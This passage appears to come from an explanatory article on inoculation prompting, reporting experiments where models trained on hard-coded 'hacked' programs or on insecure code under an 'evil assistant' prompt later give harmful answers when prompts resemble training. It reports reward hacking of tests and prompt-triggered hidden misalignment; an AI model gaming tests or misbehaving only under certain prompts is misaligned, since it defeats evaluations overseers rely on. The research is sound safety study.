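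A model may even learn something useful from hacked examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model entirely on programs with hard-coded answers. With two of the four prompts tested, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. But permitting hacks doesn't fix the tests, and if a model exploits them on nearly every attempt, there are few legitimate solutions for the reward to reinforce.

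A runner also knows which category a run belongs to, while a model has to infer this from the text it is given. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Without a prompt, the trained model behaved well on unrelated questions. But some harmless prompts, including one that told it to be truth-seeking, led it to give harmful answers that the original GPT-4.1 didn't give.

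They then tried a setup closer to Anthropic's, in which a model learns from its own answers. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they asked it about other subjects under that exact prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a version that had learned from another model's answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment in the version that had learned from its own answers.

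These experiments trained models on fixed sets of examples, not by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how large the gap is in Anthropic's models. But they show that a model can pass the usual tests without a prompt and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. A developer who uses inoculation prompting therefore needs to test the model with such prompts too.
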